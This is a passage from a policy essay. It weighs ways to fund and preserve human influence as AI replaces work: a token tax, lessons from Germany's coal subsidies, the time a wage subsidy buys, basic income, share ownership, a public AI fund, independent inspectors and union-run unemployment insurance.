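Governments could tax AI companies' profits instead, but multinational companies can shift profits to low-tax countries by transferring software and other intangible property to affiliates there. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, which would add a percentage to the price of AI use. At a rate of 10%, an AI company that billed $1 for tokens would owe 10 cents to the customer's country. The company could not avoid the tax by running its models elsewhere, and countries without AI companies would also receive money.

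Tax authorities would need to know how many tokens an AI company had sold, but the company could count the same text in different ways, secretly switch to a cheaper model, or misreport the hidden tokens a model produces while reasoning. Irwin and colleagues would make the cloud companies that run the models responsible for checking. A cloud company would first compare the AI company's figures with its own records. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway's taxation of oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model generated its output.

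Only this last method would work now, because the other two have unsolved technical problems. It is also the one AI companies have most reason to resist, because it exposes their trade secrets. A business that runs an openly available model on its own computers would escape all three checks. Irwin and colleagues suggest registering advanced chips internationally and building monitoring into the hardware, which would be a much bigger undertaking than a sales tax.

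A more basic weakness of their design as a way to fund jobs is that it would tax only final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment. Someone who subscribes to a chatbot would pay the tax, but a firm that buys AI to replace its clerks would not. The tax would therefore do little to discourage firms from replacing workers, and it would miss much of the AI use that made the subsidy necessary.

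Even if the tax covered businesses, a tax set as a percentage of the price would raise less per task as AI became cheaper, while the subsidy would have to rise. Assume that the token bill is the whole cost of AI and that the tax's small effect on the subsidy needed can be ignored. If AI does an hour's worth of human work for $5, a 10% tax raises $0.50. Funding a $25 subsidy for one hour of human work then takes the tax on AI work that would take a person 50 hours. If the AI price falls to $0.50, the tax raises $0.05 and the subsidy rises to $29.50, so funding it takes the tax on 590 hours' worth of work. At the 2% rate in Casar's bill, the figures would be 250 and 2,950 hours.

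AI use might well grow that fast, because cheaper AI is worth using for more things. A government could also charge a fixed amount per token, which would not fall with the price. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage tax, which would raise less per token if a company made its model more efficient and passed the savings on to customers. Their claim that the tax, unlike one on computation, would stay constant when a model became more efficient is true of a fixed charge but not in this case.

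The tax also has to survive foreign opposition. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed the revenue of large digital companies, and Canada abandoned its tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries such as the EU could resist this pressure better than a single country could. They propose passing the law while governments still have a reason to care what their citizens want, but applying the tax only once AI is producing exceptional profits or growth.

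### Sixty years of German coal

Expensive subsidies can nevertheless last a very long time, as European farm subsidies have. Clean Energy Wire's *Study offers critical look at German government energy subsidies* reports the conclusion of researchers Claus-Friedrich Laaser and Astrid Rosenschon that subsidies, once they exist, often burden a budget for decades. German hard coal is a useful example because buyers had a cheaper substitute for almost the whole time it was subsidized.

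*Coal transition in Germany* (Brauers, Herpich and colleagues, 2018) reports that German coal had been unable to compete with imports since 1964. In *Save our Coal!* (2001), the economist Hans-Werner Sinn calculated that mining German coal cost four times as much as importing American coal. According to BMWK, the German economics ministry, state aid covered the difference between production costs and sales revenue, provided it did not exceed the difference between those costs and the price of foreign coal. The cost to the public therefore depended partly on the world price of coal, much as the cost of subsidising human workers to compete with AI would depend on the price of AI.

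In 2001 the subsidy was about €3.7 billion for 66,000 jobs, or €56,000 per job. Sinn, who wanted to abolish it, said the money could have kept the miners in luxury hotels. By 2016 only about 6,000 miners were left, and the federal and state governments had set aside up to €1.22 billion for the year, or roughly €200,000 per miner, although some of it paid for closing mines. *Hard Coal Subsidies* (Frondel, Kambeck and Schmidt, 2007) put the total by then at more than €165 billion in real terms. Oei (2020) puts it at €330 billion or more, including indirect support.

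The people who benefited from the subsidy had good reasons to defend it. Reitzenstein, Popp and colleagues (2022), in *Structural change in coal regions*, describe a coalition of politicians, companies and unions in the Ruhr, the main mining region, that long treated the decline as a temporary crisis. Brauers and colleagues report that mining and steel companies refused to sell unused land to new employers because they feared losing skilled workers to them. Much of the public money meant to help the region change went to coal and steel. Sinn complained that politicians were still using the hardship argument, first made for the miners, to protect the miners' grandchildren, when the industry could have shrunk painlessly by not hiring new miners.

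In 2007, Frondel and colleagues thought support would very likely continue well into the next decade and perhaps beyond. That February, however, the federal government, two coal-mining states, the mining company RAG and the miners' union agreed to end it by 2018. Parliament was supposed to review the decision, but removed the review clause in 2011, and the last two mines closed on schedule. D-EITI's *State Subsidies and Tax Concessions* (2024) explains that underground workers who lost their jobs at 50 or older could receive payments for up to five years, until their pensions began. These payments run until 2027.

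The subsidy lasted about sixty years but did not preserve the jobs. The number of miners fell from about 600,000 in 1957 to 190,000 in 1977 and 6,000 in 2016. *Western Europe's Long Retreat from Coal and Implications for Energy Trade* (Steenblik and Mateo, 2020) describes a similar pattern elsewhere. Governments paid for mining to shrink without mass unemployment, and subsidised mining eventually disappeared in one country after another. A programme meant to preserve human control would need to keep people in their jobs, and continued funding would not guarantee that.

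Germany's coal subsidy was also small enough to afford. At its peak in 1996, it cost €6.7 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP. Paying $25 an hour to keep 10 million Americans in work would cost about 1.6% of US GDP, and 50 million would cost about 8%. Coal is therefore good evidence that a rich country can protect one uncompetitive industry from foreign rivals for decades, but weak evidence that it could protect a third of its workforce.

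### How much time a subsidy buys

Slowing the decline of coal mining did help people. The Ruhr lost almost 500,000 mining jobs without compulsory redundancies, and the total number of jobs in the region hardly changed. In Lusatia, in eastern Germany, lignite (brown coal) mining jobs fell from 80,000 to 8,000 between 1990 and 1999, and unemployment reached 20%. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of a slow decline, because much of Lusatia's other industry collapsed at the same time.

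Leicht similarly argues for slowing full automation when it threatens to outpace the institutions that have to cope with it, because people might notice the damage only after losing the leverage to repair it. Kulveit and colleagues also accept that stopgaps may be important steps towards something more robust.

A fixed subsidy buys less time than one might expect. Suppose AI starts out costing as much as a worker, does equally good work, and halves in cost every h years. A subsidy of s on a wage of w saves the job until the cost of AI falls to w − s, which takes

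h × log₂(w / (w − s)) years.

The table applies this to a wage of $30 and a halving time of two years.

| Subsidy per hour | Time until AI is cheaper again |
|---|---|
| $10 | 1.2 years |
| $20 | 3.2 years |
| $25 | 5.2 years |
| $29 | 9.8 years |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but its oversight duties for uses such as hiring will not apply until December 2027. A subsidy of a third of the wage would have lost its effect long before then. Firms may take a year or two to install AI after it becomes cheaper, which would help a little, but they can also prepare while the subsidy lasts.

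The Ruhr shows how easily people can waste the time. For about three decades, policy there aimed mainly to preserve coal or find one big industry to replace it. The region got its first university in 1965, and Reitzenstein and colleagues consider education and research among the most useful investments, but policy did not seriously support a wider range of industries until the late 1980s. World Resources Institute's *Germany* adds that long opposition to the coal phase-out raised its cost, while later cooperation with the unions made it easier.

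A temporary subsidy would preserve any control only if the government used the time to set up arrangements that would last after the payments stopped. It would need a tax on AI that it could collect without trusting the companies' own figures, and agreements with enough other countries to withstand retaliation. People would need a claim on the income from AI that a later government could not easily cancel. Leicht points out that present institutions also have no way to share the gains internationally, and often treat unemployment as temporary.

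People would also need ways to influence decisions even when nobody needs their labour. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that argue for a person's interests, and rules to keep law and science understandable to humans. They also propose measuring how many major company decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. Without these figures, a government could not tell whether the subsidised jobs were preserving any human control. Most of these ideas are still only research topics, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

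The case for a temporary subsidy is therefore reasonable, but it depends on reforms starting when the payments do, because workers can still strike then and the state still needs their taxes. The case is strongest for work that cannot move abroad. Ending the payments would also be harder than ending Germany's coal subsidies, because Germany could support a 50-year-old miner until he drew a pension, whereas a 25-year-old accountant would be about forty years from retirement.

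## Would the same money buy more control if it were spent differently?

Suppose a government has $30,000 a year to spend on each person whose job AI could do. If the job pays $30 an hour and AI can do it for $5 an hour, a subsidy of $25 an hour is needed to make the worker as cheap as AI, so $30,000 covers 1,200 hours, or about three days a week. The worker earns $36,000 a year, of which the employer pays $6,000. The government could instead give the person the $30,000 in cash, buy them shares in AI companies, build up a public fund that owns such shares, or hire inspectors.

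None of these options would do much to restore people's influence as taxpayers. They differ much more in which other kinds of influence they support and in who can take that influence away.

### A job or the cash

The job pays $6,000 more than the cash and takes 1,200 hours, so the worker earns an extra $5 for each hour worked. If the worker values their time at more than that, Korinek and Juelfs would phase out the job unless it had other benefits.

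The job also makes the worker dependent on an employer. Someone with a basic income can turn down bad terms, and Rothstein's simulation suggests that payments without a work requirement push wages up, but these advantages last only while employers need people.

But a person at home with a basic income has no orders to refuse, and will probably not know when a hospital's admissions system starts turning away unprofitable patients. They also lose the skills needed to check the system. The shared experience of work may sustain support for redistribution, as Leicht argues, although nobody has tested whether subsidised work would do this.

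Workplaces also help people organise. *Changes in union density in the Nordic countries* (Kjellberg, 2025) cites a Norwegian survey in which 40% of union members said a colleague or union representative at work had recruited them. It also cites research that found that having a union at a workplace almost doubles the chance that an employee belongs to one.

Cash alone seems to do little to increase political activity. In the trial described in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, a non-profit organisation gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. The larger payment had no detectable effect on voting or other political participation. Some participants became more active, but OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that many of them attributed this to factors such as their social networks. One woman started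 going to political events after making a friend while volunteering at a clinic. The trial also found some evidence that the larger payment made people see work as more important, including as a condition for receiving government help.

A Finnish experiment had a different result. In 2017 and 2018, the government paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month without conditions. About 173,000 others stayed on unemployment benefits of roughly the same value, which they would lose if they found a job and could lose if they stopped looking for one. *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, by Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, found that the unconditional payment raised turnout in local elections by about 3 percentage points, from 36%. The effect persisted in national elections after the payments ended.

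Extra money does not seem to explain the Finnish result. Turnout rose among recipients who stayed unemployed, whose income hardly changed, but not among those who found jobs and so had a salary as well as the payment. Hirvonen and colleagues urge caution about this comparison because finding a job was not random, but their survey evidence suggests that unconditional payments increased people's trust in politics and their sense that they could influence it. If that is right, the terms of a payment matter more than its size, and a subsidised job that an official can withdraw might not have the same effect.

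Even a large rise in turnout would not give people a say in which jobs companies automate. Liu, in *Beyond Redistribution*, argues that a basic income compensates people only after companies have made those decisions, and may encourage companies to automate more aggressively because the state will support the workers they replace. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a basic income leaves automation unchanged, so the second claim is uncertain. The first is stronger, and it also applies to ordinary wage subsidies. Liu would rather give workers a voice through unions, industry-wide bargaining and employee ownership.

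### Owning the machines

*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI makes labour less important and capital more important. If so, giving people capital seems sensible. TIME argues for spreading ownership widely, with ordinary people building businesses using AI systems that they control and run on affordable hardware. These owners could withhold something the economy uses, but if thousands of other people offered the same service, a customer could switch at once, so each owner would have as little leverage as a worker whom AI can replace.

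Shares would also provide little income at first. If they paid 5% a year, $30,000 of shares would bring in $1,500 a year. If share prices stayed the same, the government would have to buy $30,000 of shares every year for 20 years before the shares paid as much as the basic income.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Millidge, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that ownership would keep people in control even then. It compares people living off AI to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government, but they lost most of their relative power within 100 to 200 years. The new wealth came from factories and railways, and much of it went to people who had started with little.

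Buying a share of everything would not fully solve this problem. An index fund mostly holds established companies, while much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new ones, some of which need little outside money. Millidge argues that unless the original owners capture all the new wealth, their share of the total has to shrink. Suppose total wealth grows at a rate of g a year and the original owners' wealth grows at only a fraction c of that rate. After t years, their share of the total is

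((1 + cg) / (1 + g))ᵗ

times what it was. If c is 90%, their share takes about 240 years to halve when the economy grows by 3% a year, but only 30 years when it grows by 30%. People without wages would have to live on their returns, so they would reinvest less than rich owners and their share would shrink faster.

Shareholders also have limited control over managers, who know far more about the company and care more about each decision. Some founders protect themselves further by holding shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls about 60% of the votes at Meta with roughly 13% of its shares. Millidge expects the gap in knowledge to widen once AI systems run companies faster than their owners can follow.

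This argument has weak points. Readers of a version of the essay posted on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, and that people whose own AI systems reliably served them would not be at a disadvantage to managers. Millidge also expects that people could become much richer even as their share shrinks, and that their political power on Earth would outlast their economic power.

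Millidge mostly assumes a peaceful transition, and so writes more about dilution than about seizure. But governments have taken property from millions of small owners at once. In late 2010, Hungary's government told about three million people with private pension savings that they would stop earning state pension rights unless they handed the savings over. About 97% gave in. These savers had votes and jobs as well as property, so people with property alone would probably find it even harder to resist.

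### A public fund

People with a few shares each will rarely vote them together, so a public fund could give them more influence over companies. But buying a large stake would take a long time. Senator Bernie Sanders estimates that a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies would be worth around $7 trillion. If the government spent $30,000 a year for each of 10 million people, or $300 billion a year, it could buy that stake in about 23 years if prices did not change.

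Sanders would instead take the shares through a one-time 50% tax, which companies would pay in stock. His office announced the bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, in June (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, 2026). A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares, according to Newsday (2026). In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders adds that the government would also have equal representation on each company's board. The fund could therefore block decisions, including ones that made money for the other owners. The bill is unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). However, Stanciuc (2026) reports that 69% of Americans support moving half of AI companies'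 stock into a public fund (*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*).

The fund is the only option here that would give the public's representatives a direct vote on what AI companies do. But seven political appointees would hold those votes. If elections stopped constraining the president, the fund would add to the president's power over the economy and do nothing for citizens.

The fund would also give the government a reason to protect the companies' profits. A safety rule that cut their value by 10% would cost a $7 trillion fund $700 billion. The same conflict arises with smaller stakes. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) notes that the reported talks raised questions about conflicts of interest in regulation. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that AI companies may want public investment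 partly as insurance against regulation.

Paying people an income from the fund could weaken its control. Suppose it paid out 5% of its value each year, about $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 per American. Fast-growing companies often pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the money. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, it would lose half its votes in about 14 years.

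Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded public fund since 1982. Hirvonen and colleagues cite research that found these payments increased voter turnout. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

### Independent inspectors

Inspection costs so much less than income support that a government could fund a large inspection body and still spend nearly all of the money on incomes. Paying 10 million people $30,000 a year would cost $300 billion. One per cent of that, $3 billion, would pay for 20,000 inspectors if each cost $150,000 a year, including equipment and support staff. For comparison, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has long stationed its own inspectors at nuclear plants, costs about $1 billion a year.

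Inspectors support one kind of influence very well, the power to refuse, if the companies they inspect neither choose nor pay them, as in the Gujarat trial. They would also need access to company records and the authority to stop an AI system. But inspectors can enforce only the rules they have, and their work would give most people no direct power or income.

A government can weaken inspectors by cutting their budget or replacing their leaders. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed one of the five members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. It could help to have some inspectors answer to workers instead of the government. A British law of 1872 let miners appoint two fellow miners to inspect the pit, at the miners' expense. Inspections like these require an organised workforce, which public money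 could also support.

### Unions that run unemployment insurance

*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that the United States let unions and similar groups run unemployment insurance. A worker who lost a job could choose a state fund or one run by a certified labour organisation. The fund would pay benefits, help the worker find a job and arrange training. Payroll contributions from employers and workers, along with federal subsidies, would finance it. The plan is meant to bring workers who lose their jobs into contact with unions as well as to support those workers. In a poll, at least half of voters backed the idea after hearing arguments on both sides.

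PERI's *Solidarity Insurance* proposes a broader version that would replace 60% of lost wages for at least six months and pay benefits to strikers. In the earlier strike example, a worker who earned 50 a day would lose 20 per day on strike instead of 50, while the employer would still lose 30. This would help workers hold out, but only in jobs where a strike still costs the employer money. PERI also proposes a tax on AI platforms to fund extra benefits for people whom AI replaces.

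Similar reforms might raise employers' payroll costs for unemployment insurance from about 0.6% of wages to 2% in normal times, an increase of $840 a year for a worker earning $60,000. The $30,000 that pays for three days a week of one subsidised job could cover that increase for about 35 workers. The insurance would cost far more during mass unemployment.

Unions run unemployment funds in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, and pay out benefits in Belgium. This is called the Ghent system, after the Belgian city that began subsidising union funds in 1901. In 2023, 68% of employees in Sweden belonged to a union, compared with 50% in Norway, which has no such system, and 10% in the United States. The whole gap between Sweden and Norway is in the private sector, where membership is 64% in Sweden and 38% in Norway. The two countries differ in other ways, but Kjellberg shows that changes to the funds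 changed membership.

In 2007 a centre-right Swedish government sharply raised the fees for unemployment insurance funds and abolished the tax relief on those fees and on union dues. Unions lost 245,000 members in two years, and membership fell from 77% of employees to 71%. In Finland, an independent fund founded in 1992 let people insure themselves without joining a union. Böckerman and Uusitalo (2006), in *Erosion of the Ghent System and Union Membership Decline*, concluded that this fund was the main reason union membership fell by more than ten percentage points in less than ten years. They attributed only about a quarter of the fall to changes in the workforce and labour market.

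The system's ability to strengthen unions while jobs disappear is its most useful feature for an automating economy. Between 1990 and 1993, unemployment rose from 3.1% to 16.5% in Finland, and union membership rose by seven percentage points. In Sweden, unemployment rose from 2.4% to 10.2% and membership by four points. Unions did not see the same growth in the 2008 financial crisis, partly because Sweden had by then tied each fund's fees to unemployment among its members. Under the same rule during automation, insurance would become most expensive in the occupations that AI was replacing. Sweden dropped the rule in 2014, but membership among manual workers continued to fall.

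The funds can also lose their connection with unions. About one in four members of Swedish union funds does not belong to the union, and in the hotel and restaurant fund three in four do not. By law, the funds are separate from the unions and can spend their money only on benefits (Lindellee and Berglund, 2022, *The Ghent system in transition*). The state also decides who qualifies and how much they receive. Høgedahl and Kongshøj warn that unions that rely on the funds to recruit members are vulnerable when governments change the rules.

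An American version would start with much weaker unions, which mostly have to win recognition one company at a time. In a small first step, a coalition of unions and community groups in Maine has helped thousands of people apply for unemployment benefits and other support since 2022, according to Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Benefits Administration*. Helping people apply doesn't necessarily bring them into unions. Even strong membership would not give replaced workers the power to stop production, but an organisation could help them vote together, go to court and defend their payments.

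### The options compared

In the table, E marks entries based mainly on evidence, often from a related policy, and A marks entries based mainly on argument. Entries of "none" follow from the policy's design.

| Option | Withdrawing work | Taxes | Discretion | Spending | Ownership | Voting and organising | Who can take it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised job | Little if a substitute is ready (E) | Little (A) | Some if the post has legal authority (A) | Some (A) | None | Contact with colleagues helps, pressure from officials hurts (E) | Employer, local official or parliament (E) |
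| Basic income | Some while employers need people (A) | None | None | Some (A) | None | Slightly higher turnout in one trial, no change in another (E) | Parliament (A) |
| Individual shares | None | Little (A) | None | Little at first (A) | Weak, and likely to shrink (A) | Little (A) | New owners through dilution (A), governments through seizure (E) |
| Public fund | None | Weaker, as the state gains its own income (E) | None | Little (A) | Strong for the fund's board, indirect for citizens (A) | Dividends may raise turnout (E) | Government (E) |
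| Independent inspectors | Some if machines cannot run without them (E) | None | Strong for inspectors (E) | None | None | None | Government, through budgets and appointments (E) |
| Union-run insurance | Some while employers need people (A) | None | None | Some for people out of work (A) | None | Strong if the state keeps fees low (E) | Government, through fees and rules (E) |
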